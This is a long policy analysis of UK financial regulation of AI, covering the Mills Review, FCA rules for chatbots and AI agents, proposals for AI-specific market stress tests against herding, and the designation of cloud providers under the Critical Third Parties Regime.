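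PIMFA, the trade body for wealth managers and financial advisers, welcomed Mills's attention to the regulatory perimeter and wanted a "level playing field for regulated firms". Its members pay for authorisation, insurance and compensation schemes, and compete with a chatbot whose maker pays for none of them. They would benefit commercially if that competitor faced the same costs, but their complaint is still fair, because customers who use the cheaper service have no protection.

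Greg Davies of Oxford Risk, which applies behavioural science to investing, doubted that giving everyone a "plausible-sounding chatbot" would close the advice gap. He argued that AI improves outcomes only if firms build it around a real understanding of the client and record why a product suited that person. Financial advisers already have a similar legal duty. A general-purpose tool may never ask about relevant circumstances, such as the state of a user's roof, and the user may not know to mention them.

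UK Finance, the banks' trade body, was more worried about regulators acting too soon. Writing about AI agents in November 2025, it argued that regulators should not introduce new rules or guidance "prematurely" and should aim any intervention at points of genuine uncertainty (UK Finance, 2025). The FCA defends its reliance on existing frameworks by saying on its website that they "mitigate many of the risks". This claim is reasonable for a bank that uses AI but much weaker for general-purpose tools, because the frameworks do not apply to them.

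A better argument against direct regulation is that providers might refuse to discuss money with British users. People who cannot afford an adviser would then lose free explanations of how pensions work, as well as the risky recommendations. Enforcement would also be patchy, because anyone can download an open model and run it at home, with no provider for the FCA to authorise.

Both problems are less serious if the rule is narrow. If a provider needed authorisation only when its tool recommended a specific investment to a specific person, the tool could still explain, compare and calculate. The provider would have to train or instruct the tool not to make such recommendations, as banks already do with theirs. Some users would get round the restriction, but most people in the nurse's position would not try.

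### The FCA's position by December

According to Grice, Rusu said in the October speech that AI could "blur the boundary between regulated and unregulated activity". She called on AI providers to add "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers" to financial information and advice from their models. She set no deadline, and companies outside the regulatory perimeter do not have to comply with her request.

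Good disclaimers could correct the mistake that many young investors made about regulation. They would not help someone who had already lost money, and might weaken her case in court. People also get used to warnings, so a line at the end of every reply saying that it is not financial advice may have little effect on someone who has just read three paragraphs about her own pension.

Three days after the speech, Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI despite the risks, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). If that holds, the FCA has set aside one of the options Mills wanted it to consider, leaving new guidance or the current approach.

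The FCA has supported bringing chatbots under the Online Safety Act, a 2023 law that requires online services to assess and reduce the risk of illegal content. The Act was designed for search engines and services where users share content with one another, so it is poorly suited to chatbots that only answer their own user. Extending it could require providers to act when a chatbot directs people to a fraudulent investment scheme. But recommending a technology fund to someone who needs the money for a new roof is bad advice about a legal product rather than illegal content. Ofcom, the communications regulator that enforces the Act, can impose heavy fines but does not settle individual complaints or award compensation, so the person who followed that advice would be no better off.

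By early December the FCA appears not to have announced the result of a perimeter review. A&O Shearman had told clients in July that the FCA "will" carry one out within three to six months, but the Mills Review could only recommend it. Six months from the Mills Review's publication was 6 January 2027, so the FCA was not yet late. Rusu said in October that the FCA was working on six of Mills's seven recommendations, but it is not clear which one it had left out.

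### Recommendation 5: agents that act for consumers

The perimeter works differently when an AI system carries out transactions. If the nurse's AI agent buys the fund, takes out a loan or pays a bill, financial law has regulated those activities for years. A company already needs the FCA's permission to start payments from someone's bank account, arrange loans or manage investments for other people.

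In its November expectations for AI agents, the FCA warned technology companies that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation, as Stan (2026) reports in *UK finance watchdog warns AI agent builders they may need a licence*. Some products may need it at launch, while others may come to need it as they develop, according to Albu (2026) in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*. The FCA was already talking to companies that wanted to offer personal agents to people in the UK. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) lists arranging borrowing, facilitating payments and making investment decisions as the abilities that could bring a company within scope.

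A general-purpose chatbot that tells the nurse to buy a fund is outside the regulatory perimeter, in the FCA's view, but an agent that buys it for her is probably inside. A provider could try to avoid needing authorisation by having its agent prepare the purchase and leaving her to confirm it. Whether that works will depend on how much the agent has done, because arranging a purchase can be a regulated activity even when somebody else completes it.

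Mills's fifth recommendation addresses the problem that authorisation alone does not make agents safe to use. PwC's *FCA-commissioned review sets seven-point AI agenda for retail finance* (2026) describes it as a trusted framework for AI agents taking part in financial services. In October the FCA said it would develop a framework with industry, other regulators and the leading AI developers. The framework would cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

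Suppose the nurse tells an agent to move up to £500 a month into whichever of her savings accounts pays the most. Identity means her bank can tell that the software contacting it belongs to her and not to a thief. Delegated authority means the bank knows what she has allowed, including the £500 limit, and can reliably learn when she has changed her mind. Execution means making the transfer correctly, once, and to the right account.

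The hardest part is deciding who is accountable when the agent makes a mistake. Suppose it misreads the nurse's instruction and moves £5,000 into an account that charges her for early withdrawal. Banks must normally refund payments that a customer did not authorise. The nurse authorised the agent but not this payment, and the bank may have had no way to know that. She could blame the agent's developer, which might say that her instruction was ambiguous. Unless the framework or the law settles who pays, each company has a reason to send her to another.

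*FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the FCA wants agents to have clear limits to protect consumers. A limit that the bank also enforced would have stopped the £5,000 transfer. This is probably the most useful protection available until liability is settled, because it does not depend on the agent working properly.

The FCA cannot write the whole framework alone. Digital Watch's *The future of agentic AI* describes a March 2026 paper by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which brings together the FCA, Ofcom, the Information Commissioner's Office and the Competition and Markets Authority. Agents can trigger duties under financial, data protection, competition and online safety law at once, and the paper identifies gaps that sector-based regulators were not set up to handle. The nurse's agent would hold her bank details and choose between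 competing products, so at least three of those regulators would have an interest in it.

Mills suggests that if agents become common, money might move continuously as they look for better deals, which could in theory change prices in savings and insurance. Banks pay low rates on some accounts partly because customers rarely leave. The first people with agents would gain from switching, but banks might then stop offering the introductory rates that reward it. The FCA had set no deadline for the framework by October.

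### Recommendation 7: a free public service

Mills's last recommendation, the public-interest AI service, is for people who cannot pay for the most advanced tools and might otherwise rely on a weaker one or none. Aveni reports that it would be free and that the FCA would convene it with HM Treasury and other bodies. Mills worries that unequal access to good AI could widen the gap between people who manage their money well and those who struggle.

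MoneyHelper, a free service backed by the UK government, offers guidance on debt, pensions and everyday finances. An AI version could answer far more people at any hour and help them work through their own figures. It would also have no reason to favour one company's products, whereas a commercial provider might one day accept payment to promote them.

A free AI service would have trouble reaching the people it is for. Those in Mills's survey who saw no benefit in using AI to manage their money were generally older and on lower incomes, and making the service free does not give them a reason to start. People who already like ChatGPT would have to be persuaded to use a second tool for questions about money, which they might do if it were more accurate or if someone took responsibility for its answers.

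If an AI service only explains and compares funds, users can learn how funds work but will have to ask someone else whether to buy a particular one. If it makes personal recommendations, it will need authorisation or a special exemption, and the government will have to decide who compensates users when a recommendation is unsuitable.

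## Stress tests for AI-driven market shocks

The MPs also feared that AI could make a market crash worse. In paragraph 23 of the January report, the Treasury Committee said the Bank of England and the FCA "must conduct AI-specific stress testing" to prepare firms for AI-driven market shocks. In a stress test, the authorities describe a severe but plausible scenario and find out how much firms would lose, how they would react and whether they could keep operating.

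In City AM's *Financial services are not prepared for AI risks*, Hillier wanted the tests to show whether firms could withstand a widespread AI outage. The recommendation, however, is about market shocks, which AI could cause even when every system is working as its owner intended.

### How similar models can deepen a fall

If many funds use similar AI models and data, they may all sell the same assets at the same time, which is known as herding. PYMNTS's *Bank of England Warns of Higher Market Volatility From AI-Driven Trading* reports the Bank's warning that herding could amplify shocks and lead to bigger sell-offs.

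In a hypothetical example, ten funds hold the same bond, and each has an AI model that will sell £1 billion of it once the price falls far enough. Each £1 billion sold lowers the price by 1% of its starting level.

In one version of this market, the ten funds built their models separately. The first sells after a fall of 3%, the second after 6%, and so on up to 30% for the tenth. In the other, they all use the same model, which sells after a fall of 5%.

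| | Total fall after bad news that takes 4% off the price | Total fall after bad news that takes 5% off the price |
|---|---|---|
| Ten different models | 5% | 7% |
| One shared model | 4% | 15% |

When the funds have different models and bad news takes 5% off the price, the first fund sells and the fall reaches 6%. That prompts the second fund to sell, which takes the fall to 7%. The third fund won't sell until the fall reaches 9%, so the selling stops. With the shared model, the same news makes all ten funds sell at once, and the price falls by 15%.

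With the shared model, nobody sells after the milder news, so someone who had seen only small shocks might conclude that the model had made the market more stable.

A fund that tested itself alone would also miss the danger. Its risk manager would calculate that a 5% fall makes the fund sell, that the sale deepens the fall to 6%, and that the fund can cope with that. To predict the 15% fall, the manager would need to know what the other nine funds would do.

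Real markets have other investors who may buy when prices drop, and AI does not necessarily make funds more alike. PYMNTS also reports that better risk management and more personalised investment strategies could reduce herding. AI's effect on herding depends on how many different models firms use and how much the data behind them overlaps.

An example of crowded selling came in March 2026, after war broke out between Israel and the United States on one side and Iran on the other. The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) says that some hedge funds closed widely held positions in gilts, which are UK government bonds. Hedge funds cut their net borrowing against gilts by £19 billion, or 21%. The interest rate on two-year gilts rose by one percentage point, compared with 0.61 points for the American equivalent, and the FPC thought the hedge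 funds had amplified the rise.

The market kept functioning, and the FPC did not blame AI. A few funds with similar strategies and a lot of borrowed money can cause this problem without AI. That weakens the case for a test specific to AI, because an ordinary test of crowded positions would catch some of the same danger. But regulators can more easily see that two hedge funds hold the same bonds than that two AI models would react to the same news in the same way.

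### What Hall told the MPs

Jonathan Hall of the FPC had published a speech on AI in markets before he gave evidence in October 2025. Mutton recommended it to the Treasury Committee when he listed herding and disruption in critical markets among the risks. Hall said the speech covered risks to whole markets, and gave the example of herding or closer links between firms making the gilt market more fragile.

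At the hearing, Hall expected high-frequency market makers, firms that use computers to quote prices at which they will buy and sell, to be among the first to adopt cutting-edge AI. He worried that if their models were very successful, traders with the best model would win business from everyone else, and those without it would stop trading. The market would become more efficient but also more brittle, because one kind of model would dominate it. In the example above, this would also remove some of the investors who might have bought as the ten funds sold.

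Hall compared this to Long-Term Capital Management, an American hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. The fund had taken far too much risk, and prices moved away from its estimates after the Asian financial crisis and Russia's default. Hall said its model of asset values had not become wrong.

A trading model could also have a hidden flaw that appears only when conditions change. Hall thought the managers responsible for a model could deal with this by examining it and keeping an off switch. He thought the dominance of one kind of model was a harder problem, because regulators would have to monitor how varied the whole market was.

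Grady asked whether Hall had done any contingency planning for an AI-driven crash. Hall replied that the Bank had run a system-wide stress test, which was not about AI, and could use an AI-driven scenario in a future one. He said this "could be pretty valuable" once the risks had developed and the Bank was able to think of a scenario, but he did not say that the Bank should run such a test now.

Coghlan suggested that a crash could be good in the long run if credit markets kept working. Hall said the FPC tries to make the system resilient, and that UK households, companies and banks were fairly well placed to withstand a shock. He did not argue that regulators should prevent every crash. On this view, an AI stress test would be worth running if it showed where a crash could stop people from borrowing or making payments.

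### The tests that already existed

The MPs acknowledged that the authorities already ran simulated cyber attacks on individual firms, a cyber stress test in 2024 and market-wide exercises, but found that none was specific to AI.

Hall said the cyber and operational tests assume an important service has gone down. Firms must show what they would switch to and whether the back-up could handle the volume. The Bank also looks at how quickly they could recover and reconnect to one another, because a firm may choose a plan that suits itself but not the system. These tests are close to the outage test Hillier described, but they would not detect ten trading models that were all working properly and about to sell.

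A system-wide market exercise is much better suited to detecting herding. The Bank presents banks, funds and other investors with the same hypothetical shock, finds out what each would do, and examines how their actions would interact. If it had done this with the ten funds, it would have learned that they all planned to sell at a fall of 5%. The exercise under way in March 2026 covered private markets (investment and lending outside the public stock and bond markets). The Bank was also using smaller "desktop" tests to study the gilt market.

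AI would make these exercises harder, because a fund manager can usually tell the Bank how they would respond to a shock but may not know how an AI model would. The Bank might need firms to run their models on the scenario and report the results. Hall also mentioned adversarial testing, which uses AI to search for conditions in which a model fails. That could find a flaw in one fund's model, but the Bank would still have to combine results from many funds to detect herding.

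The Bank's main test of whether banks have enough capital can include a severe fall in markets without specifying whether AI caused it, and the cause may not matter much for a bank's losses. An AI-specific test would be most useful for working out how far and how fast prices could fall.

### How far the Bank accepted the demand

The day after the January report, a member of the House of Lords asked the government what it was doing to develop AI-specific stress testing. Livermore (2026) replied for HM Treasury on 3 February, in *Financial Services*, that the department worked closely with the regulators to monitor evolving risks from new technologies.

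Breeden gave the Bank's own answer in April. She agreed with the MPs that stress tests and scenario analysis were valuable for understanding AI, particularly because nobody knows how quickly the technology will develop. She noted that the FPC had said this in April 2025 and that she had discussed it in a speech in October 2024. She then described three pieces of work.

The Bank was using scenario analysis to study how AI could affect the economy and the main financial markets. It intended to use the results to make sure its wider stress tests, including system-wide ones, covered a broad enough range of outcomes. The analysis included the effects of investment in AI, so it could cover a crash in the shares of AI companies. In March, the FPC thought the valuations of American AI companies were "particularly stretched".

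The Bank was also working with authorities in other countries on simulations of AI agents that trade in financial markets, to learn when such agents would herd and make a shock worse. Breeden said the work could also explore how to design the agents' objectives to take account of the public interest. For example, a developer could train a trading agent only to make money, or also penalise it for selling heavily into a falling market. The simulations could show how much difference the penalty made.

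The third piece of work was adding AI scenarios to the Bank's cyber and operational tests.

Bruce reported that the Bank was "testing the risks" from AI, which fairly summarises this work. But the MPs had asked for a stress test of firms, and Breeden did not promise an AI-specific one or give a date for adding AI to the existing tests. The Bank accepted the MPs' reasoning and part of their request, but kept control of when and how to act on it.

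The Bank could learn more about herding from the simulations than from a questionnaire to firms, and regulators need to understand the danger before they can write a good scenario. But a simulation of imaginary agents cannot show whether a particular fund could pay its lenders after a 15% fall. The MPs wanted firms to be ready for a shock, which requires the firms to take part in the test.

### The FCA's share

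The MPs also addressed their demand to the FCA, which supervises many of the fund managers and trading firms that might do the selling. According to Wiles, the FCA replied in April by citing its coordination with the Bank on risks to the system and to firms' operations. Regulation Tomorrow adds that the FCA wanted a system-wide response to AI's effect on cyber resilience and was exploring new ways to contribute. Neither account mentions a stress test by the FCA.

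The FCA could reasonably let the Bank run market-wide exercises, since the Bank has more experience with them. The FCA would still need to help choose the firms and find out which models they use.

### What the FPC saw in April and July

The FPC's April assessment, agreed at its 27 March meeting, gives the best reason for the Bank's caution. For each of the four areas it was watching, the committee considered how large the risk was, where it was heading and whether the authorities had good enough data to monitor it. Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, is a member of the FPC and attended the meeting.

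According to the Bank of England record, there was little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment. One important reason was that firms found these systems so hard to interpret and predict that they thought the risk of using them for important work outweighed the likely gain. If that is right, a test of AI trading in spring 2026 would mostly have examined behaviour that did not yet exist.

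But the FPC also warned that adoption could accelerate significantly as the technology improved and firms changed their minds. It was particularly concerned about AI agents. A firm deciding whether to use one will consider its own profits and losses, but not the full cost to others if markets become more prone to sharp movements. Each of the ten funds in the example could have good reasons to buy the shared model, and none would have to pay for all the damage when the price fell by 15%. This concern led the FPC to ask for further work on agents.

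The wider market looked more fragile in July. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publishes latest Financial Stability Report* (2026) reports that the FPC found a significant increase in leverage, or investment with borrowed money, in equity markets. Investors who have borrowed may have to sell when prices fall because their lenders demand more security. Their sales would worsen any herding by AI models, even if these investors used no AI.

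The FPC's new work on AI that summer included three scenarios for how advanced models might change cyber risk and affect financial stability. The committee used them to think about the problem and did not require firms to take them as a test.

### Many firms failing at once

On 9 July, Bailey (2026) described those scenarios to Hillier, who had written to him about advanced AI and cyber security. The governor said the Bank was still working to add AI scenarios to its tests, including the FPC's system-wide cyber stress tests. He thought this work would now probably need to give more weight to "simultaneous multi-firm disruption" and to failures that spread through shared technology suppliers.

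This could make the tests much harder to pass. If a cyber attack stops one bank from making payments, its customers may be able to use another bank, and other firms can help it recover. But if ten banks can't make payments on the same morning, each bank's plan may depend on help from the other nine. Bailey also wanted the Bank to consider whether its tools and arrangements for coordination would still be good enough if AI left less time to contain an attack.

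His letter moved the Bank closer to the outage test that Hillier wanted. It did much less to advance the recommendation on market shocks, because it covered cyber attacks and technology failures, not trading. Three months after Breeden's reply, the Bank was still "working to incorporate" the AI scenarios, the same words she had used in April.

### What the Mills Review could add

The Mills Review could not settle this dispute, because it covered retail finance, while the shock the MPs described would probably begin among professional investors. Mills was also advising the FCA, not the Bank, which makes its own decisions about stress tests.

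But Mills shows that herding could be a problem in retail finance too. His definition of herding covers consumers as well as firms, and he warns that shared models, data and suppliers could produce correlated behaviour across the financial system. Suppose a million savers let AI agents built on the same model move their money. If the agents all misread a rumour about a small bank and each moved £5,000 out of it, the bank would lose £5 billion of deposits, perhaps before its staff had worked out why.

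The FCA, the PRA and the FPC would all help deal with this imaginary bank run. Mills's second recommendation, to strengthen coordination and oversight across the system, is meant for problems like this.

Much of that recommendation builds on existing arrangements, such as Rathi's seat on the FPC and the PRA head's attendance at the FCA Board. Mills suggests that the FCA and PRA might consider more formal ways to look at risks across the sector together. He wants the FCA to work out with its partners which committees and networks deal with each kind of AI risk, so that every kind is covered. He also recommends closer work with the AI Security Institute, a government body that studies advanced models, and with international groups of regulators.

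His most specific proposal is a plan for responding to AI incidents that affect many firms or authorities. It would set out when to escalate a problem, who does what and how they communicate. The authorities could rehearse it in scenario exercises, with foreign regulators where relevant. These exercises would give crisis managers useful practice, but would not show whether firms had enough cash to get through a crisis.

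Mills comes closest to the MPs' position earlier in the review, where he writes that supervision will need to include "stress-testing how systems behave together", a need the ten-fund example illustrates. But his second recommendation says that the authorities can continue to manage AI's risks to financial services through firm-level supervision and regular coordination, and it does not call for such a test. If Mills is right about what firm-level supervision misses, the recommendation does not go as far as his own analysis warrants.

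His sixth recommendation might help more. The tools he suggests for the FCA include some that would analyse trading data across markets and others that would detect when many firms rely on the same AI model or data supplier. The Bank would need this kind of information to design a realistic test, and Hall told the MPs that the variety of models in a market was hard to monitor.

### No date for a test

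As of early December 2026, neither the Bank nor the FCA appears to have run an AI-specific stress test of firms or announced a date for one. The Bank had planned to repeat its roundtables with firms during the year, and its AI Consortium was due to publish a report covering how AI could make shocks spread faster between markets. The roundtables and the report could both inform a future stress test.

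The delay has probably done little harm so far, because few firms in the 2026 survey had or planned AI agents for executing trades. But the survey offers only limited reassurance, because a few large trading firms can affect a market more than hundreds of small ones, as the hedge funds showed in March.

The timing of the Bank's other tests is also a problem. The Bank has decided to run its main test of bank capital every two years instead of every year, so the next test after 2025 would normally be in 2027. A full system-wide exercise takes many months. If the Bank waits until AI agents are common in trading to start designing a scenario, it may not have results until well after the risk has appeared. A desktop exercise on herding, like those it already uses for gilts, would take less work to start with.

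## Dependence on a few cloud and AI companies

In July 2026, Bailey warned about failures that spread through shared technology suppliers. British banks had already experienced a small one on 20 October 2025, when part of Amazon Web Services (AWS) stopped working. AWS sells cloud computing, renting out computers, storage and software over the internet. *UK govt pressed on safeguards for financial firms after Amazon server outage* (Gerace, 2025) reported that the failure disrupted more than 1,000 companies worldwide, including Lloyds, Halifax and the Bank of Scotland.

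Those three lenders belong to one group, so this fell far short of a collapse of British banking. But the fault, in northern Virginia, also affected the British government. *Amazon Web Services*, a parliamentary answer by Murray (2025), lists the Home Office, the tax authority, the benefits department and the driver licensing agency among the bodies affected.

### Why a good supplier can still be a danger

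Moving to the cloud often makes sense for a single bank, but banks that share a provider can all fail at once. Suppose ten banks run their own computers and each loses one day of service a year, almost never the same day. If they all move to a cloud provider that fails for one day every five years, each bank has a fifth as much downtime. But when the provider fails, all ten banks go down, and a customer with accounts at two of them can't use either.

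Hillier told ministers in November 2025 that the three largest providers supplied 73% of cloud services in the UK. A bank can depend on one of them without choosing it, because the company that checks its payments for fraud may rent computers from Amazon Web Services.

AI adds another supplier to the chain. A bank that uses a large language model usually rents it from the developer or through a cloud provider. Two models can respond differently to the same instructions, so a bank that changes models has to test again how its system treats customers. It can't safely switch models during an outage.

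The MPs also worried that the main suppliers were American. w.media's *AWS outage raises concerns in UK* quotes Hillier as asking whether HM Treasury was concerned that "seemingly key parts of our IT infrastructure are hosted abroad". Dean feared that a few American technology companies would buy many of the best British AI firms. Lucy Rigby, then Economic Secretary to the Treasury, replied that the UK could not be independent in such a globalised industry but could be more resilient and secure.

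### How the Critical Third Parties Regime works

Financial regulators mostly have power over the firms they authorise, and a cloud company does not need authorisation to rent computers to a bank. HM Treasury (2024) cites FPC warnings from 2017 and 2021 as the background to changing this. Parliament then passed the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023, which allows HM Treasury to designate a supplier as critical if a failure in its services could threaten the stability of the UK financial system or confidence in it. HM Treasury must consider how important the services are, and how many and what kinds of firms use them.

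The Bank, the PRA and the FCA consulted on rules for these suppliers in December 2023. According to Financial News' *Regulators seek views on how to recover cost of overseeing cloud providers* (2026), suppliers wanted to limit the cost of complying, while financial firms wanted more information and accountability from them. The regulators published the final rules in November 2024. The rules took effect on 1 January 2025 but apply only to designated companies, and no company had been designated by then.

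Linklaters' *UK lays out six-month process to choose critical third parties* and the evidence of James Fairburn, a Treasury official, describe how a company comes under the regime:

1. The regulators recommend a supplier to HM Treasury.
2. If HM Treasury sees merit in the recommendation, it writes to the supplier, which has three months to respond.
3. HM Treasury considers the evidence and takes up to three more months to decide.
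4. If it decides to designate, it tells the supplier which services the regime will cover and makes regulations that name the company.
5. The regulators' rules apply as soon as the regulations take effect.

The regulators can then demand information, investigate and enforce their rules. *The Bank of England Now Oversees Your Cloud Provider*, from Compare the Cloud, lists the main duties they can impose on a supplier: to rehearse severe failures, assess its own resilience, report incidents in stages to the regulators and affected firms, and undergo a review by an outside expert.

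Rigby told the MPs that the regime applies wherever a company is based, and that the regulators can publicly censure a supplier or set conditions on its services. The harshest conditions would be difficult to use, because stopping banks from using a large cloud provider would cause the disruption the regulators were trying to prevent.

If HM Treasury had designated AWS before October 2025, the regulators could have required it to rehearse a failure like the one in Virginia and to keep Lloyds informed during the failure itself. They could not have guaranteed that the server would keep working. Designation would not have helped the tax authority, because the regime covers only services to the financial sector. Banks also remain responsible for planning for a supplier's failure.

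### The letters and the November hearing

Hillier wrote to Rigby on the day of the outage. Computer Weekly (2025) reports that she asked why HM Treasury had not designated AWS, although it had been able to since January. Rigby replied on 29 October and confirmed to the Committee six days later that HM Treasury had not yet designated any company.

At that hearing, on 4 November, Dame Harriett Baldwin asked whether HM Treasury was assessing any suppliers. According to the Treasury Committee transcript, Fairburn declined to say whether the regulators had recommended one, and Rigby explained that the names were commercially sensitive. Fairburn said the process took about six months once HM Treasury began talking to a supplier. Baldwin asked whether any would be designated within a year. "The short answer is yes, I suspect that there will be," Rigby said. Financial Institutions News' *Treasury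 responds to criticism over delays in designating critical third parties* points out that the government had never given a date before.

Dean had a stronger complaint. AWS and Google Cloud had both told the Committee on 9 October that they expected to be designated, so HM Treasury could not easily blame the delay on reluctant companies. "You cannot be happy with that," he told Rigby. She replied that the authorities already monitored operational failures closely and had activated their usual response to the AWS outage, but acknowledged that Parliament had created the regime because "something more is needed".

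At the same hearing, Grady asked Rigby whether she agreed that the Bank and the FCA were monitoring AI for now and would step in if something went wrong. "Yes, we do," she said, an admission the MPs could have made more of. Five months later, HM Treasury and the regulators rejected the charge that they were taking a wait-and-see approach.

The witnesses and the chair also disagreed about who could start the process. Fairburn told Baldwin that HM Treasury could not begin until the regulators recommended a company. Hillier said that the Act required HM Treasury only to consult them, so ministers could have started the process for AWS after the outage. "We should check," Fairburn replied. Hillier asked for a written answer, and Rigby wrote to the Committee again on 13 November.

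The regulators' later account of the process fits Hillier's reading. According to the FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026), HM Treasury decides which suppliers to include, "generally based on recommendations from the regulators". If HM Treasury could have acted without a recommendation, it was responsible for the delay even if none had arrived.

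The European Union acted faster than the UK. Reuters' *Amazon, Google named by EU among 'critical' tech providers for finance industry* (2025) reports that EU regulators designated 19 companies as critical, including AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft, on 18 November, five days after Rigby's second letter. The EU's rules had also begun to apply in January 2025. One difference is that three EU financial regulators can designate suppliers without a separate decision by a finance ministry.

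### The MPs' deadline and the replies

In January 2026 the MPs demanded that HM Treasury designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. They criticised the Treasury for being "so slow" and asked the FPC to press it to act. The FPC can make recommendations to the Treasury but cannot designate companies itself.

HM Treasury said in April that it expected to make its first decisions in 2026. This in effect accepted the MPs' deadline, but the Treasury did not promise that those decisions would cover every major provider or any AI company. Breeden, replying for the Bank, could offer only to study and monitor AI suppliers.

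At this point, Hillier complained of HM Treasury's "apparent inertia". The dates suggest she was partly wrong. The first designations took effect on 13 July, so if the process took the usual six months, HM Treasury had written to the companies by about mid-January, before the MPs published their report. Rigby had already mentioned "good engagement with a number of companies" in November. HM Treasury was probably halfway through the process when Hillier complained, but it had refused to say so, and she could judge only by the results.

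The MPs' pressure may still have mattered. The outage and the November hearing obliged a minister to publicly give a rough date for the first designations, and HM Treasury met it almost four months early. The MPs' earlier letters and questions probably had more effect on those designations than their January report did.

### The first nine companies

Bailey told Hillier on 9 July that he expected designations "in the next few days". HM Treasury announced them the next day in *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, which names four companies: Oracle's British company, Microsoft's Irish company, and the AWS and Google Cloud companies for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

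Their designations took effect 18 months after the rules did and almost nine months after the AWS outage. Rachel Blake, who had succeeded Rigby, wrote to Hillier on the day of the announcement. Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from Economic Secretary to the Treasury on Critical Third Parties Regime* (2026) quotes her as calling the decision "an important first step". She expected further designations, but only of a small number of suppliers.

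*The Digital Sovereignty Brief #5* (Information Matters, 2026) reports that all four companies have American parents and that three are incorporated in Ireland or Luxembourg. HM Treasury consulted the regulators and the four companies. It published no impact assessment, and Parliament could not annul the regulations. The MPs had won the designations they wanted but had little say over which companies and services HM Treasury included.

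The companies had to send the regulators a first assessment of their own resilience by about 13 October. On 4 November, the Bank and the FCA wrote to Hillier about the regime and disruptions at Google Cloud, which they had overseen for less than four months. Oversight cannot stop every failure, so it is fairer to judge the regime by whether banks hear about problems sooner and recover faster than they did in October 2025.

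On 17 November HM Treasury added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3 to its list of critical third parties. Wraight (2026) reports in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* that BlackRock supplies investment technology to other institutions through its Aladdin platform. Bloomberg is best known for market data, and Form3 processes payments. This second group extended the regime from general computing to services built for finance.

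The inclusion of BlackRock's Aladdin platform also shows how narrow the regime is. The regime deals with breakdowns, so the regulators can ask BlackRock whether Aladdin would keep running in a crisis. But many fund managers using the same tools could sell the same assets at once even if Aladdin were working perfectly. The MPs' fear of this herding needs a different remedy.

The authorities have not yet decided who will pay for the oversight. On 24 November the regulators asked for views on how to calculate and charge the fees, with replies due by 19 January 2027. Financial News reports that they also want income figures from companies that think they might be designated next.

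### No AI laboratory on the list

HM Treasury described its first four choices as cloud service providers, and none of the five it added in November is an AI laboratory. OpenAI and Anthropic, which mainly develop AI models, were still not on the list in early December. The Treasury Committee had seen AI developers as part of the problem from early on. In September 2025 it wrote to Anthropic and others to ask for their views on regulating AI in the UK.

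However, some cloud companies also provide AI. Google develops the Gemini models, while Microsoft and Amazon sell access to their own models and those of other companies. HM Treasury could reasonably say that it had already designated some of the major AI providers as cloud companies. How much this helps depends on which services it included, because the regulators oversee only those critical to the financial system.

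Even thorough oversight of a cloud company would not cover the other companies whose AI models it supplies. For example, an insurer might use an independent laboratory's model through AWS to sort its claims. If the laboratory releases a faulty update, the model may sort claims wrongly even though AWS's servers are working normally. Moving to Microsoft's cloud might not help, because the same faulty model could be in use there.

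When Hillier mentioned the 73% figure in November 2025, Rigby objected that "cloud is not the same as AI". Rigby was right, but her objection became a problem for HM Treasury when it answered a demand about both AI and cloud providers with a list of cloud companies.

By then the MPs seemed to have softened their position too. In January they had given HM Treasury until December to designate the major AI providers. Lewis Silkin's *UK designates first technology providers under the critical third parties regime* (2026) reports that the Committee welcomed the July designations, said that the government "may need to consider" specific AI firms as the use of AI expanded, and wanted close monitoring in the meantime.

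HM Treasury has a good legal reason to wait before designating AI companies, because it can designate a supplier only if disruption could threaten the whole financial system or confidence in it. If an AI company's model had gone down for a day in 2026, many bank employees would have had to summarise documents themselves, but payments would mostly have continued. The Bank and FCA survey found that few firms had let AI agents handle the most sensitive jobs.

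Designating a company takes about six months once HM Treasury starts talking to it, and firms could come to depend on a model much faster than that. The regulators could reduce the delay by assessing the largest AI laboratories now, so that a recommendation is ready if banks begin to use their models for payments or lending on a large scale.

### What Mills says about suppliers

Mills expects AI to create "significant dependencies on suppliers who hold market power" over the core operations of financial firms. A few companies control the most capable models, the computers that run them and much of the data. He thinks this concentration could affect competition and national sovereignty as well as resilience, and that smaller firms might not get advanced AI on fair terms.

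One of his concerns is lock-in, where a customer stays with a supplier because leaving costs too much. For example, a small lender might pay £200,000 a year for a model until the developer raises the price to £300,000. A rival might offer a similar model at the old price, but the lender would have to spend £400,000 rebuilding its systems and repeating its tests. Recovering that money would take four years, so the lender would probably pay the increase. A large bank might get a discount by threatening to leave.

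The developer in this example has not failed, and the Critical Third Parties Regime would not help the lender. The regulators can ask a designated supplier whether its service is resilient, but the regime gives them no general power over the supplier's prices.

The Mills Review also considers who will control access to customers. People may come to choose financial products through an assistant built into their phone, a general-purpose app, a comparison service or their own AI agent. Whoever owns these tools could decide which products people see and in what order. A bank might then depend on the same technology company for both the AI model its staff use and access to its own customers.

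He does not think AI will necessarily make markets less competitive. It could make it cheaper to start a financial firm and help digital companies grow quickly, while established banks may be able to use their data and customers' trust to bargain with suppliers. Which effect is stronger will depend partly on how much the technology companies compete with each other, and the FCA has only a little influence over that.

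The review could not meet the MPs' demand, because Mills was advising the FCA and only HM Treasury can designate a supplier. The FCA also published it just four days before HM Treasury announced its first choices, too late to affect them. Under the regime, the FCA can only recommend a company and help oversee it once it is designated. But Mills wants the FCA to look beyond individual firms to the models and infrastructure they share, which could help it decide which AI companies to recommend.

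The FCA will soon have better information for this. From 18 March 2027, many larger firms must tell it when they enter or significantly change an important arrangement with a supplier, and report on these arrangements every year. The FCA's *Reporting material third party arrangements* says the information will help the regulators identify potential critical third parties. It could also help with the suppliers Bailey worried about in July, which serve several sectors but may be too small to designate.

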